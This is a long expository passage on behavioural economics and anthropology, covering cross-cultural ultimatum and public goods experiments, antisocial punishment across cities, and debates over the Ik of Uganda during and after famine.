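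Responders looked more selfish than proposers. In about half the societies they accepted almost every offer, as people who cared only about money would. In some places they had few low offers to reject, but almost half of the offers to Tsimane responders were 30 percent or less, and they accepted them all. Henrich and colleagues' conclusion that no society behaved purely selfishly therefore depends in many cases on what proposers did.

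Some willingness to give to an anonymous person seems common to all these societies. In an essay that Evonomics republished in 2016, Henrich contrasts this with chimpanzees, which do not reject offers in the ultimatum game and show no measurable concern for whether others get a fair share. Chimpanzees do fetch things for people, so the contrast may apply only to dividing rewards, not to helping in general. A tendency found in all fifteen societies also need not be innate, since every society teaches children something about sharing.

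### Markets, teamwork and individual traits

To find out why the societies differed, the fieldworkers ranked them on several features of daily life before analysing the data. For most of the rankings, they stood in a line, and each compared the society he or she had studied with those studied by the people on either side. They swapped places until nobody needed to move.

One ranking, "payoffs to cooperation", measured how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga and Tsimane ranked lowest, and Lamalera, where hunting whales takes large crews, ranked highest. Another ranking, market integration, measured how often people buy, sell or work for wages. Because societies with more trade also tended to have larger settlements and more political organisation, Henrich and colleagues averaged the rankings for market integration, settlement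 size and political organisation into one index.

Mean offers were higher in societies with higher payoffs to cooperation and in those with a higher market index. A one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in a society's mean offer. Together, the two measures accounted for 47 percent of the variance in mean offers among societies.

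That figure refers only to differences between the societies' averages. The society someone came from accounted for only about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers. If we simply multiply the two figures, markets and payoffs to cooperation account for roughly 6 percent of the variation among individuals. People within each society differed a great deal, and most of those differences remain unexplained.

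Age, sex, education and relative wealth did not predict offers once the researchers allowed for differences between societies. Within societies, wealth predicted behaviour in only one of 12 sets of data, from a public goods game among Orma men. Even people who worked for wages mostly offered no more than neighbours who did not. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people learn norms from the whole group. If others copy successful traders, trade could change a community's norm without leaving a lasting difference between those who trade and those who do not.

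This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly. They mostly recorded facts such as age and land, and also did not measure empathy or other aspects of temperament. Their results therefore do not show that differences between people's minds are unimportant.

### A second round with better measures

The first round had weaknesses. Fieldworkers ranked societies by judgement, and they ran the game differently. One used packs of cigarettes instead of money, and another explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to dividing the fat of a hunted animal. The original researchers replied that offers also differed widely when the same experimenter used the same procedure. Henrich, for example, found mean offers of 26 percent among the Machiguenga, 34 percent among the Mapuche of Chile and 48 percent in Los Angeles.

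They also repeated the project with a standard script, random samples of adults and a stake of one day's wage. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) reports results from 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of which were new. This time they measured market integration as the percentage of a household's calories that it bought, averaged across each community. Population averages ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 percent in Accra, Ghana, and in a small town in Missouri.

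Participants played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. In the last game, one player divides money with a second, who has no say, and a third player watches and can pay to punish the first. If the stake is $100, the third player receives $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 from the first.

Communities that bought more of their food made higher offers in all three games. A difference of 20 percentage points in bought food went with offers 2 to 3.4 points higher, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size, community size and religion. Market integration alone accounted for 52 percent of the variation in the populations' mean dictator offers, or 71 percent without the Au, who were again an exception because they bought only 1 percent of their food but gave fairly generously. The Sursurunga, a second group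 from Papua New Guinea that the researchers had added because the Au were so unusual, also gave fairly generously. But even the full statistical models accounted for only 10 to 14 percent of the variation in individual offers in each game.

Christians and Muslims offered about 6 points more than other participants in the dictator game and 10 points more in the ultimatum game, though the dictator game estimate was imprecise. Religion made no clear difference to offers in the third-party game. Henrich and colleagues treat the religion results as tentative because few participants lacked a world religion, and those who did lived in only some of the populations. The effect disappeared when they allowed for differences between continents.

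Willingness to punish rose with community size instead. The researchers asked players in advance which offers they would punish, and used the answers to find the smallest offer each would let pass. According to their statistical model, the most common minimum would be zero in a community of 50 people and half the stake in a community of 5,000. Their explanation is that gossip can keep people in line where everyone knows everyone, while larger communities need many people willing to punish strangers. The Hadza did not fit this pattern well in the first round, when they rejected nearly a quarter of offers despite living in some of the smallest communities.

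The results also count against the idea that people are fair to strangers solely because of instincts that evolved for life in small camps. Henrich and colleagues argue that this idea makes it hard to explain why fairness and punishment vary so much, or why people in the smallest communities punish so little. The results do not rule out an innate ability to learn different rules in different places, which the studies of children also support.

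### Do markets make people fairer?

A correlation across 15 societies does not show what caused what. Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban made this objection in another commentary on the 2005 article, pointing out that researchers cannot randomly assign people to cultures. Henrich and colleagues had already said they could not tell the direction of the effect. Trade might teach people to be fair to strangers, or it might spread more easily among people who already are. Standardising the games made the correlation more credible but did not solve this problem.

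Some of the researchers' own evidence also points the other way. In Bolivia, the fieldworker compared five Tsimane villages at different distances from San Borja, the only market town. Offers differed between villages, but a village's distance from the town did not predict them. Distance to market opportunities did not predict offers among the Au or Gnau either.

Henrich's reply in the Evonomics essay relies on later fieldwork by Devesh Rustagi among Oromo herders in Ethiopia. The nearest market was a few hours away for some groups and a full day for others. People who lived closer were more cooperative in an anonymous game, even after Rustagi allowed for wealth, literacy, land and other differences. Customary rights tie these groups to their land, so cooperative people could not simply have moved nearer to the market. Groups with more cooperative members were also better at enforcing local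 agreements to protect forests. Henrich reports that Maarten Voors and colleagues found similar results in Burundi.

The Ethiopian evidence makes it more likely that markets cause at least some of the difference. But it is not experimental, so markets may have grown up near groups that were already cooperative, or something about towns other than trade may affect cooperation. The Tsimane result also suggests that living near a market does not change behaviour everywhere.

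### What a cash game measures

A low offer does not mean someone is generally uncooperative. In the same Evonomics essay, Henrich says the games measure norms for brief dealings involving cash, not "generosity to family or loyalty to friends". A Machiguenga man who keeps most of the money may spend it on his relatives, and his neighbours may think he should. People in market societies are used to dealing with strangers for cash, so the game may resemble their daily lives more than his. Henrich and colleagues accept that people might have divided meat, honey or tobacco differently.

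The players were also not anonymous to the experimenter, who handed out the money and knew what each person chose. Gerd and Thalia Gigerenzer noted in their commentary that players may therefore have wanted to impress this wealthy outsider. Henrich and colleagues replied that offers did not depend on how long the fieldworker had lived in the community. People in small-scale societies also usually offered less than students, even though they knew the experimenter better. In the second round, the researchers ran four sets of dictator games in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what. The extra secrecy made a difference only in the American group.

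The economist Ken Binmore raised a more basic problem in his commentary, arguing that people start an unfamiliar game by following whichever everyday norm it resembles, and that enforcement in everyday life sustains that norm. The Orma, for instance, immediately compared a one-round public goods game to *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as a school or a road, and contributed 58 percent on average. Richer Orma gave more, as the custom requires, but wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game. They seem to have been applying a specific rule that their community strictly enforces outside the game.

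Henrich and colleagues agree that people bring habits from home, but argue that players can also tell when nobody will find out what they did. If they couldn't, people in small communities, where reputation matters most, should have been especially quick to reject low offers, but many of them accepted almost anything. Henrich and colleagues think people come to value the norms themselves. Yet a single round cannot show whether the Orma would have kept contributing after learning that free riders went unpunished. Testing this requires many rounds with the same players, in which researchers can add or remove the power to punish.

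## Public goods experiments with and without punishment

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran repeated public goods games with and without the option to punish. The payoffs were simple enough to work out by hand.

### What each player earns

Four players each receive 20 tokens, worth real money, and decide how many to put into a group project. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the project, whoever contributed it. A contributed token therefore becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, a loss of 0.6.

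The table shows what one player earns, depending on what the other three do.

| Player's choice | Others contribute nothing | Others contribute everything |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 20 tokens | 20 | 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 |
| Contribute all 20 tokens | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 |

In both columns, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping everything. But if all four players do so, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of 32.

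In the version with punishment, players then see what each of the others contributed and can reduce someone's earnings by 3 tokens for each token they spend. Suppose one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, so the free rider has 44 tokens and the others have 24 each. To make free riding worse than contributing, the others must bring the free rider below the 32 tokens that contributing would have earned. They must spend at least five tokens to do this, which removes 15 and leaves the free rider with 29.

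Each punisher would still earn more by letting the other two pay, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. In the last round, purely self-interested players would not punish, because the target has no later round in which to behave better. If everyone knows this, nobody contributes in the last round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the theory predicts that players will contribute nothing whether or not they can punish.

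### Why contributions decay

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this prediction in Switzerland, in papers published in 2000 and 2002. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) reports that people came to contribute more when they could punish than when they could not. In the 2002 experiment, which had 236 participants, the difference was 1.35 standard deviations. Fehr and Gächter assigned those players to new groups after every round, so a punisher was unlikely to benefit if the target contributed more afterwards.

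Without punishment, contributions usually start well above zero and then fall. One likely reason is that many people are conditional cooperators, meaning they contribute more when others do. Researchers measure this by asking people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group, then using some of those answers to determine real payments.

A made-up example shows how conditional cooperation can unravel. In a four-person group, three players each contribute 12 tokens in the first round, then match the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. The fourth player never gives anything. In the second round, the three conditional cooperators give 8 tokens each, the average of 12, 12 and zero. In the third they give about 5, and by the sixth they give fewer than 2. They are still as willing to match others as they were at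 the start, but they cannot single out the free rider, so they can only respond by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators.

Someone who gave other people's gains a fixed weight relative to their own would not behave like this. For each token contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 tokens and the other three players gain 1.2 tokens in total. Such a person would therefore contribute everything in every round if the weight were above one half, and nothing if it were below.

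People may instead dislike inequality. In a model that Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, people lose some satisfaction when they earn less than others, and usually a smaller amount when they earn more. If everyone in a group is contributing equally, a player who holds back one token gains 0.6 tokens but also gets one token ahead of everybody else. The player will contribute that token only if being one token ahead feels at least as bad as losing 0.6 tokens.

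*Voting with Feet* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2009) extends the model to groups of different sizes. If the project always multiplies contributions by 1.6, the discomfort per token must be at least 1 − 1.6/*n* in a group of *n* people, which is 0.2 for two people and 0.87 for twelve. Fehr and Schmidt put the average person's discomfort at about 0.3. In this model, a single player below the threshold prevents stable cooperation, so large groups are very unlikely to sustain it without punishment.

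Players may also learn how to earn more for themselves, as Powers and colleagues argue. Both processes could be at work, since if a few players learn to free-ride, the conditional cooperators in their group will soon stop contributing too.

### Choosing between two sets of rules

Three years before *Voting with Feet*, the same researchers published an experiment in which players chose their own rules. Gürerk (2007) describes it in full in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, and others have since tried the design with language models. In each of 30 rounds, 84 players chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then played a public goods game with everyone who had made the same choice. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. After each round, everyone saw what members of both groups had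 contributed and earned, but not who they were.

Each player would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if everyone contributed nothing. Most players initially avoided the sanctions, but by the end almost everyone had chosen them.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
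| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

In the first round, people who contributed five tokens or fewer earned 49.7 on average in the group without sanctions, but only 30.2 in the group with them, because other members punished them heavily. In the second round, even more players in the group without sanctions contributed little or nothing, so there was less to share and earnings there began to fall. From the fifth round onwards, people who contributed at least 15 tokens in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the group without them. More players then moved to the group with sanctions, and by the tenth round its members were contributing about 90 percent of their tokens.

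Players often changed their behaviour as soon as they changed groups. When they moved to the group with sanctions, 80 percent raised their contributions, and 27 percent went from giving nothing to giving everything. Of those who moved the other way, 71 percent cut their contributions, and 17 percent went from giving everything to giving nothing. This is unusually clear evidence that the same people can behave very differently under different rules.

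But the players chose when to move, and some may have moved because they had already decided to cooperate. *Voting with Feet* tested how much the choice itself mattered. Players could punish but not reward, and twelve people at a time chose between the two groups. As before, almost everyone eventually joined the group with punishment and contributed nearly everything. When Gürerk and colleagues instead assigned players to groups that grew in the same way, contributions were significantly lower. They did not differ significantly from contributions in a further version, in which the assigned groups stayed the same size.

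The near-perfect cooperation therefore depended on both the rule and the people who chose it first. In the 2006 experiment, about 13 percent of all players chose sanctions in the first round, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished others. This minority established a norm that later arrivals adopted. Of the players who switched to the group with sanctions, 63 percent began punishing immediately, although they would have earned more by contributing and leaving the punishment to others.

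If Powers and colleagues are right, people who punish should gain by it, but the early punishers in this experiment took substantial losses. A self-interested player might accept such losses to earn more later, but would do even better if someone else did the punishing. The early punishers' motives therefore fit Bowles and Gintis's account better. Later, hardly anyone needed punishing, and over the last ten rounds high contributors who punished earned 98.7 percent as much as those who did not. So people needed very little public spirit to maintain the norm once it was in place.

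Rewards did not have the same effect. Gürerk found that receiving rewards did not lead players to contribute more in the next round. When he and his colleagues offered rewards without punishment, contributions started fairly high and then fell. People have to keep paying for rewards, but a threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone cooperates. In another version, the researchers told new players how earlier groups had fared, and these players were less reluctant to join the group with punishment. They also reached full cooperation sooner and with smaller losses.

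### The same game in sixteen cities

These experiments all took place in one country's laboratories, so the players may have had similar ideas about what deserves punishment. Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the four-player game for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The students were of similar age, mostly from middle- or upper-middle-class families, and usually did not know each other. Groups stayed together for all the rounds, but nobody learned who the other members were.

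The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in nine of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen and fell over the ten rounds almost everywhere. With punishment, contributions held steady or rose, but their levels ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions.

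Which of these groups was more cooperative depended on the rules. Students in Muscat contributed twice as much as students in Melbourne when nobody could punish, but considerably less when everybody could.

The rounds without punishment always came first. Some of the increase could therefore have come from experience, or from starting afresh after ten disappointing rounds. But every city used the same order, so it does not easily explain why contributions almost tripled in Melbourne and did not change in Muscat.

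### Punishing people who contribute

Students in every city punished free riders, and the severity differed only modestly between cities. The cities differed more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, paying to punish someone who contributed as much as oneself or more. Students did this very little in Boston and Melbourne but a great deal in Muscat and Athens, among other cities. In some cities, they punished generous players about as harshly as free riders.

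Contributions were generally lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The payoffs help to explain this, because punishing free riders makes contributing worthwhile only if contributors are reasonably safe from punishment themselves. Contributing everything costs a player 12 tokens compared with contributing nothing. If free riders can expect to lose 15 tokens to punishment and contributors none, contributing leaves a player 3 tokens better off. But if contributors can also expect to lose 6 tokens, free riding leaves a player 3 tokens better off.

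In all but one city, people who gave less than their group's average tended to give more after others punished them, but the increase was smaller where antisocial punishment was more common. Shame may also have played a part. If people in some places do not see a fine as disapproval, or do not care that others disapprove, they may treat it as just another loss.

Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but could guess it was someone who had contributed more. Across the whole sample, people who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. Another possible motive is to finish ahead of others. Punishment costs the target three times as much as the punisher, so someone who cares mainly about relative standing can benefit by punishing anyone. Some people may also resent generous players for making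 them look bad, or distrust strangers who seem too generous.

To find out why the cities differed, Herrmann and colleagues compared the results with surveys of the students' countries. In the World Values Survey, people rate how justifiable tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport are. Where people condemned these things more strongly, students punished free riders more and contributors less. Antisocial punishment was also milder in countries with a stronger rule of law, measured by an index covering contract enforcement, the police, the courts and crime. Both associations remained when the researchers considered the two measures together.

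Data from so few countries cannot isolate either influence, because antisocial punishment also correlated with other features of the countries, including how far people's dealings stay within close-knit groups. The direction of causation is also unclear. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment in which higher cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, whereas cities with more antisocial punishment had lower cooperation. The paper suggests that antisocial punishment may have caused the low cooperation in those cities instead of resulting from it.

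Yet in the cities where students later punished contributors most, they already contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished. These students may have arrived with low expectations, though they had also just played ten rounds together without punishment.

A reanalysis of the same data in *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) makes the students in these cities look less hostile to cooperation. Andrews analysed punishment by how much the target had contributed, without comparing it with the punisher's own contribution. People who contributed more received less punishment in every city except Riyadh and Muscat, where there was no clear relationship. Many people who gave nothing also paid to punish others who gave nothing.

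The definition of antisocial punishment explains some of this. Suppose four players contribute 3, 6, 15 and 20 tokens, and the one who gave 3 punishes the one who gave 6. This counts as antisocial because the target gave more than the punisher, even though the target gave well below the average and the punishment might encourage a larger contribution. But contributing is worthwhile only if it reduces a player's expected punishment by more than 12 tokens, so punishing low contributors slightly more than high contributors may not be enough.

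How people use punishment depends on more than the rule that allows it. In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly used it to enforce contributions, but elsewhere they also used it in ways that discouraged contributing. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions work best alongside good courts and police, and may not be able to replace them. They also see antisocial punishment as one reason modern states discourage revenge and take over punishment.

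People may also prefer to leave punishment to a third party. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let players choose between punishing each other and paying a third party to do it, much as taxpayers fund a police force. When the third party also punished cooperators who did not help pay for enforcement, most players chose it, even though they had to pay when there was nobody to punish. People might choose differently in places where they distrust the police.

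### Do societies really differ?

Other researchers have questioned whether societies differ much in cooperation. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies in which people could cooperate with strangers at some cost to themselves. After allowing for ten differences in study design, they found very little variation between societies. Neither cultural groupings nor the factors they had chosen in advance, which included the rule of law, religion and trust, explained any of it. A separate analysis of 514 studies from 41 American states gave similar results. Spadaro and colleagues concluded that earlier research may have exaggerated the differences between modern societies.

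This conflict may come partly from combining games with and without punishment. In *Culture and cooperation*, Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) sorted the 16 cities into six cultural areas, such as English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and calculated how much of the variance in contributions each source accounted for.

| Source of variation | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
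| Cultural area | 3.9% | 21.3% |
| Group of four players | 29.3% | 35.4% |
| Individual player | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Round | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Unexplained | 43.4% | 28.9% |

The same students played in the same groups with and without punishment, yet culture's share of the variation was more than five times larger when they could punish. Such a share does not measure a fixed contribution, as Lewontin argued about genes and environments. The Herrmann experiment and the meta-analysis by Spadaro and colleagues agree fairly well about games without punishment, where cultural area made little difference. But the meta-analysis combined studies that differed in whether players could punish. If Spadaro and colleagues adjusted for study design by assuming that punishment had the same average effect everywhere, the adjustment could have hidden the differences that Herrmann and colleagues found.

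Balliet and Van Lange's meta-analysis of 83 punishment studies from 18 societies provides some support for this explanation. It found that punishment increased contributions more in societies where people trust each other more, even though such people seem to need it less. But this evidence is not fully independent, because 15 of the 83 results came from the Herrmann experiment. *Punishment*, a review of the research, also notes that the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias in favour of studies in which punishment works. Most studies with positive results also prevented players from retaliating against whoever had punished them, which is often possible in real life.

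Punishment cannot explain the whole disagreement, however. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between countries in a game without punishment. The researchers gave 50,339 people in 125 countries the same choice, adjusting the sums for local prices. In the American version, participants could take $100, or take $70 and trigger a $400 donation to a climate charity if a stranger from their country also chose $70. Worldwide, 69 percent chose the smaller sum. The share ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to over 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and countries differed about four times as much as expected by chance.

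This study has the advantage of using one game and samples that represent each country's population. Among the studies in the meta-analysis, 85 percent used unrepresentative student samples, 80 percent studied Western populations, and the rules varied widely. A statistical adjustment may not make such different games comparable. The country scores that Spadaro and colleagues derived do not correlate with those of Andre and colleagues. Andre and colleagues' scores tend to agree with the Herrmann results, although only 13 countries overlap, and with those of *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, which also used the same game everywhere. Their scores are also higher in countries where more people give blood.

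But the climate game has its own problems. Someone might take the $100 because they doubt the charity or care little about the climate, not because they are unwilling to cooperate. The stakes were also almost hypothetical. Andre and colleagues randomly chose one of 114 countries and paid a tenth of its participants, so each participant's choice had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting. In eleven other countries, the choice was entirely hypothetical.

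People who are equally willing to cooperate can also contribute different amounts if they expect different contributions from others. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, measured willingness and expectations separately in one-round games with students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. They asked each student how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, and what average they expected. Most students in all four countries were conditional cooperators, and their willingness to match others differed little between countries. But British and American students expected the other players to contribute more, and they contributed more themselves.

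Antisocial punishment was also similar in the four countries, which seems to contradict the results from the 16 cities. The number of rounds may explain the difference, because people who play only one round cannot take revenge for earlier punishment. Four countries may also be too few to show the pattern.

Given these results, societies probably differ less in how willing people are to cooperate with cooperative partners than in whether people expect their partners to cooperate. The players were anonymous strangers, so they had to base their expectations on life outside the laboratory. In the World Values Survey, 5 percent of people in the United Kingdom and 6 percent in the United States think most people are trying to take advantage of them, compared with 14 percent in Turkey and 20 percent in Morocco.

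## The Ik of Uganda in famine and afterwards

The students in those experiments had enough to eat and could lose only small sums of money. The Ik, a people of several thousand who farm, forage and keep bees in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, have faced much harsher conditions. An anthropologist who lived with them during a famine in the 1960s described parents and children competing for food. Fifty years later, another anthropologist found that the Ik shared food every day.

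### Turnbull's account

Colin Turnbull, a British-American anthropologist, worked among the Ik between 1964 and 1967. Uganda's government had turned their hunting grounds in the Kidepo valley into a wildlife reserve, and drought then brought famine in 1965 and 1966. According to Sapiens' *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*, a neighbouring people still call the famine the "year of one cup", after the government's annual ration of one cup of maize per person.

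In his 1972 book *The Mountain People*, Turnbull reported that Ik parents put children out to fend for themselves at age three, that the young pulled food from the mouths of the old, and that families hid deaths to avoid paying for funerals. In excerpts that Washington State University posted online, he says the family was "one of the first institutions to go".

Turnbull argued that the Ik had adapted to scarcity by developing a culture of selfishness, and he expected it to last. He proposed that the authorities round them up, split them into groups of about ten regardless of family, and move them to distant parts of Uganda so that the culture would disappear. If he was right, food alone would not bring sharing back, but it should if hunger itself had made people selfish.

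As evidence for his view, Turnbull claimed that healthy adults who received plenty of food for their families would eat until they vomited rather than share it, according to Time's review of *The Mountain People*. He also went back after the rains had returned. John Zada's review of the book recounts that Turnbull found the Ik now had crops but were still selfish and had left some of their fields untended. They were also still somewhat malnourished, so this was not a clean test of what happens when hunger ends.

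But the book also describes Ik who shared food, in an episode the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah recalled in The New York Review of Books in 2000. An elderly woman named Nangoli left after her husband died, and Turnbull later found her living with relatives in a village they had built across the border in Sudan. When the villagers came back from hunting, they welcomed their visitors and shared their meat and berries.

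These people were Ik too, but they had more food. This report is more credible than many of Turnbull's others because his low opinion of the Ik cannot explain it. But Nangoli's group may have been unusual. She had grieved openly for her husband, which Turnbull thought odd for an Ik, and relatives who cared about each other may have been more likely to leave together.

### Doubts about Turnbull

The linguist Bernd Heine visited the Ik in February and March 1983 and found so little that matched Turnbull's book that he sometimes felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people". *The Mountain People: some notes on the Ik of north-eastern Uganda* (Heine 1985) reports that non-Ik residents had at times outnumbered the Ik in Pirre, where Turnbull did most of his research. Some of Turnbull's informants belonged to another people, the Diding'a. Turnbull also believed that the Ik were traditionally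 hunter-gatherers, but Heine found evidence that farming had always been one of their main activities.

Heine's own visit was short, and he mainly studied language. But the Ik had been through another famine and a cholera epidemic only two years earlier, in 1981, so their society either recovered quickly or did not collapse that time.

Appiah objects that Turnbull dismisses anyone who shows kindness as unrepresentative and claims to know thoughts that nobody could have told him. For example, a girl named Adupa was shut in her home by her parents and left to starve. Turnbull writes that she had cried because she lacked love, not because her body hurt. Appiah thinks the facts are bad enough without such speculation. Turnbull's biographer, Roy Richard Grinker, said that Turnbull had "crossed the border into fiction".

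Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, accept that Turnbull's observations of selfishness may have been accurate. They disagree with his explanation, which treats the behaviour of starving people as their culture.

### Generosity fifty years later

The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend lived with the Ik throughout 2016 and returned in 2017 and 2018. She saw households share food, water, beer, clothing and money all year round. A common Ik saying, *tomora maráŋ*, means "it's good to share", and many Ik believe that earth spirits bring misfortune to people who don't. One man gave her a more practical reason, which was that everyone's granary runs out in the dry season and nobody will then help a person who has kept everything to himself.

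Townsend and her colleagues also ran dictator games with 120 adults from 18 villages. Each player received twenty coins, worth about a day's wage, and could give any number of them to an anonymous member of the community. The researchers divided the players into four groups of 30. One group heard only the basic rules. Another was told that the recipient was in need, perhaps old and hungry. A third group first answered questions about whether the spirits cause trouble for people who do not share and bring good fortune to those who do. The fourth group answered the same questions and was also told that the recipient was in need.

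Players who heard only the basic rules gave 23.3 percent on average. Those with a needy recipient gave 27.8 percent, according to a 2021 correction by Townsend and colleagues. The questions about spirits had almost the same effect as the needy recipient (Baylor University statement, 2020). Neither difference from the basic game was statistically significant, but with 30 people in each group, only a difference of roughly 12 percentage points or more would have been.

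Giving rose significantly only among players who were both told that the recipient was needy and asked about the spirits. The average across all four groups was about 30 percent, which implies that this group gave a little over 40 percent. The researchers suggest that the ideas of need and of the spirits reinforce each other in Ik life. Players may simply have wanted to please a researcher who had just asked them about the punishment of selfish people and could see how they divided the coins. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because players who answered the same questions without hearing about a needy recipient gave much less.

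The spirits are also hard to classify as either a norm or enforcement. Nobody was monitoring the players on the spirits' behalf, but someone who believes in them may feel that no choice is private. Of the 60 players who answered the questions, 46 said the spirits cause trouble for people who don't share, while only 28 said they reward those who do.

### Are the Ik as generous as other people?

Townsend and colleagues compared the results of the basic game with those of 17 similar studies, mostly from small-scale societies, in which people gave 35.4 percent on average. They used the spread of those results to calculate that the true average in a new study would probably lie between 18.9 and 51.9 percent. The Ik gave an average of 23.3 percent, which is within that range.

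This test is easy to pass, since a society that gave 19 percent, little more than half the average, would also have passed. The Ik result is therefore better evidence that they are not extraordinarily selfish than that they are as generous as the average society. The Ik result is close to the 20 percent that the Hadza gave in the earlier cross-cultural project. Across all four Ik groups, the most common choice was to give nothing, as it is among students.

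A second comparison used 445 results, mainly from Western students, who gave 27.7 percent on average. The expected range for a new study was even wider, from 9.7 to 46 percent. For the Ik, the researchers used the average across all four groups, including the one in which the needy recipient and the spirits had raised giving. They justify this by noting that the other studies also included a variety of treatments, but this average makes the Ik look more generous than the basic game does.

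Cash may also be a poor measure of Ik generosity. Townsend and colleagues say that the Ik associate money with trade, and food and housing with sharing. Many also lack the cash to pay for clinic treatment. The players were whoever was in the village when Townsend visited, so they may not represent the Ik as a whole. However, what she saw of daily life supports the view that sharing is normal.

### What happened to the norms?

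Townsend and colleagues conclude that Ik generosity had completely re-emerged within 50 years. They favour the obvious interpretation, that Ik norms survived the famine and people followed them again when conditions allowed. But nobody ran games before or during the famine, so no fall or recovery in generosity was measured. Evidence of the collapse comes mainly from Turnbull, who also admitted that much of his account of earlier Ik life was guesswork.

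The timing of the recovery is also uncertain. If Turnbull was right about his return visit, sharing did not come back with the first good harvest, which suggests that people needed time to regain their strength or to trust each other again. Survivors may have remembered the old norms and taught them to their children, or groups such as Nangoli's may have kept practising them. Some of today's norms may also be newer, since many Ik now combine Christianity with older beliefs about spirits. There is strong evidence that the selfishness Turnbull saw was not permanent, but weaker evidence about how the norms survived.

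The Maasai, herders in Kenya and Tanzania, are a similar case. In *Does Scarcity Lead to Selfishness?*, a 2021 essay in Anthropology News, Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk describe how droughts and epidemics in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries led to starvation, war and a breakdown of social relations among the Maasai. When conditions improved, they resumed *osotua*, a custom in which partners give each other livestock in times of need without expecting repayment.

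### Why sharing can fail without a change of heart

Customs like this work as insurance, which protects people best when their losses happen at different times. Suppose a household needs 10 sacks of grain a year and harvests 14 in a normal year but only 6 when its crop fails. If one of two such households has a crop failure, they have 20 sacks between them, just enough for both. If both crops fail, they have only 12, and sharing equally leaves both hungry. When each household's crop fails one year in five, independently of the other's, both fail in only one year in 25. But when a regional drought causes every failure, both fail one year in five, and sharing can never make up the shortage.

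Hunger also makes giving food away a greater sacrifice. Suppose people value others' gains 0.3 times as much as their own, and a meal is worth 1 to someone who has eaten and 10 to someone who is starving. A well-fed person will give a meal to a starving neighbour, because the neighbour's gain counts as 3 (0.3 × 10) and the giver loses only 1. If the giver is starving too, the same person will keep the meal, because giving it away would mean losing 10 for a benefit that still counts as 3.

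People may therefore stop sharing even if they care about each other as much as before. But this does not explain Turnbull's reports that adults laughed when children fell into fires, since laughing gained them no food. If those reports are accurate, concern for others must have weakened too. However, these reports also depend most on how Turnbull interpreted what he saw.

Independent evidence suggests that starvation can change how people treat each other. The *Anthropology News* essay describes a study during the Second World War in which University of Minnesota researchers kept 36 conscientious objectors on a semi-starvation diet for six months. The men lost more than a quarter of their body weight. They became apathetic, irritable and withdrawn, thought obsessively about food and developed irrational hatred of others, although they were living at an American university and not in a collapsing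 society.

Famine is a less clean test than a change in the rules of a game, because it changes people's bodies as well as their surroundings. The Ik case is good evidence that cooperation depends on material conditions, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from having less to share and how much from what hunger did to people's brains.

### Short shocks and long famines

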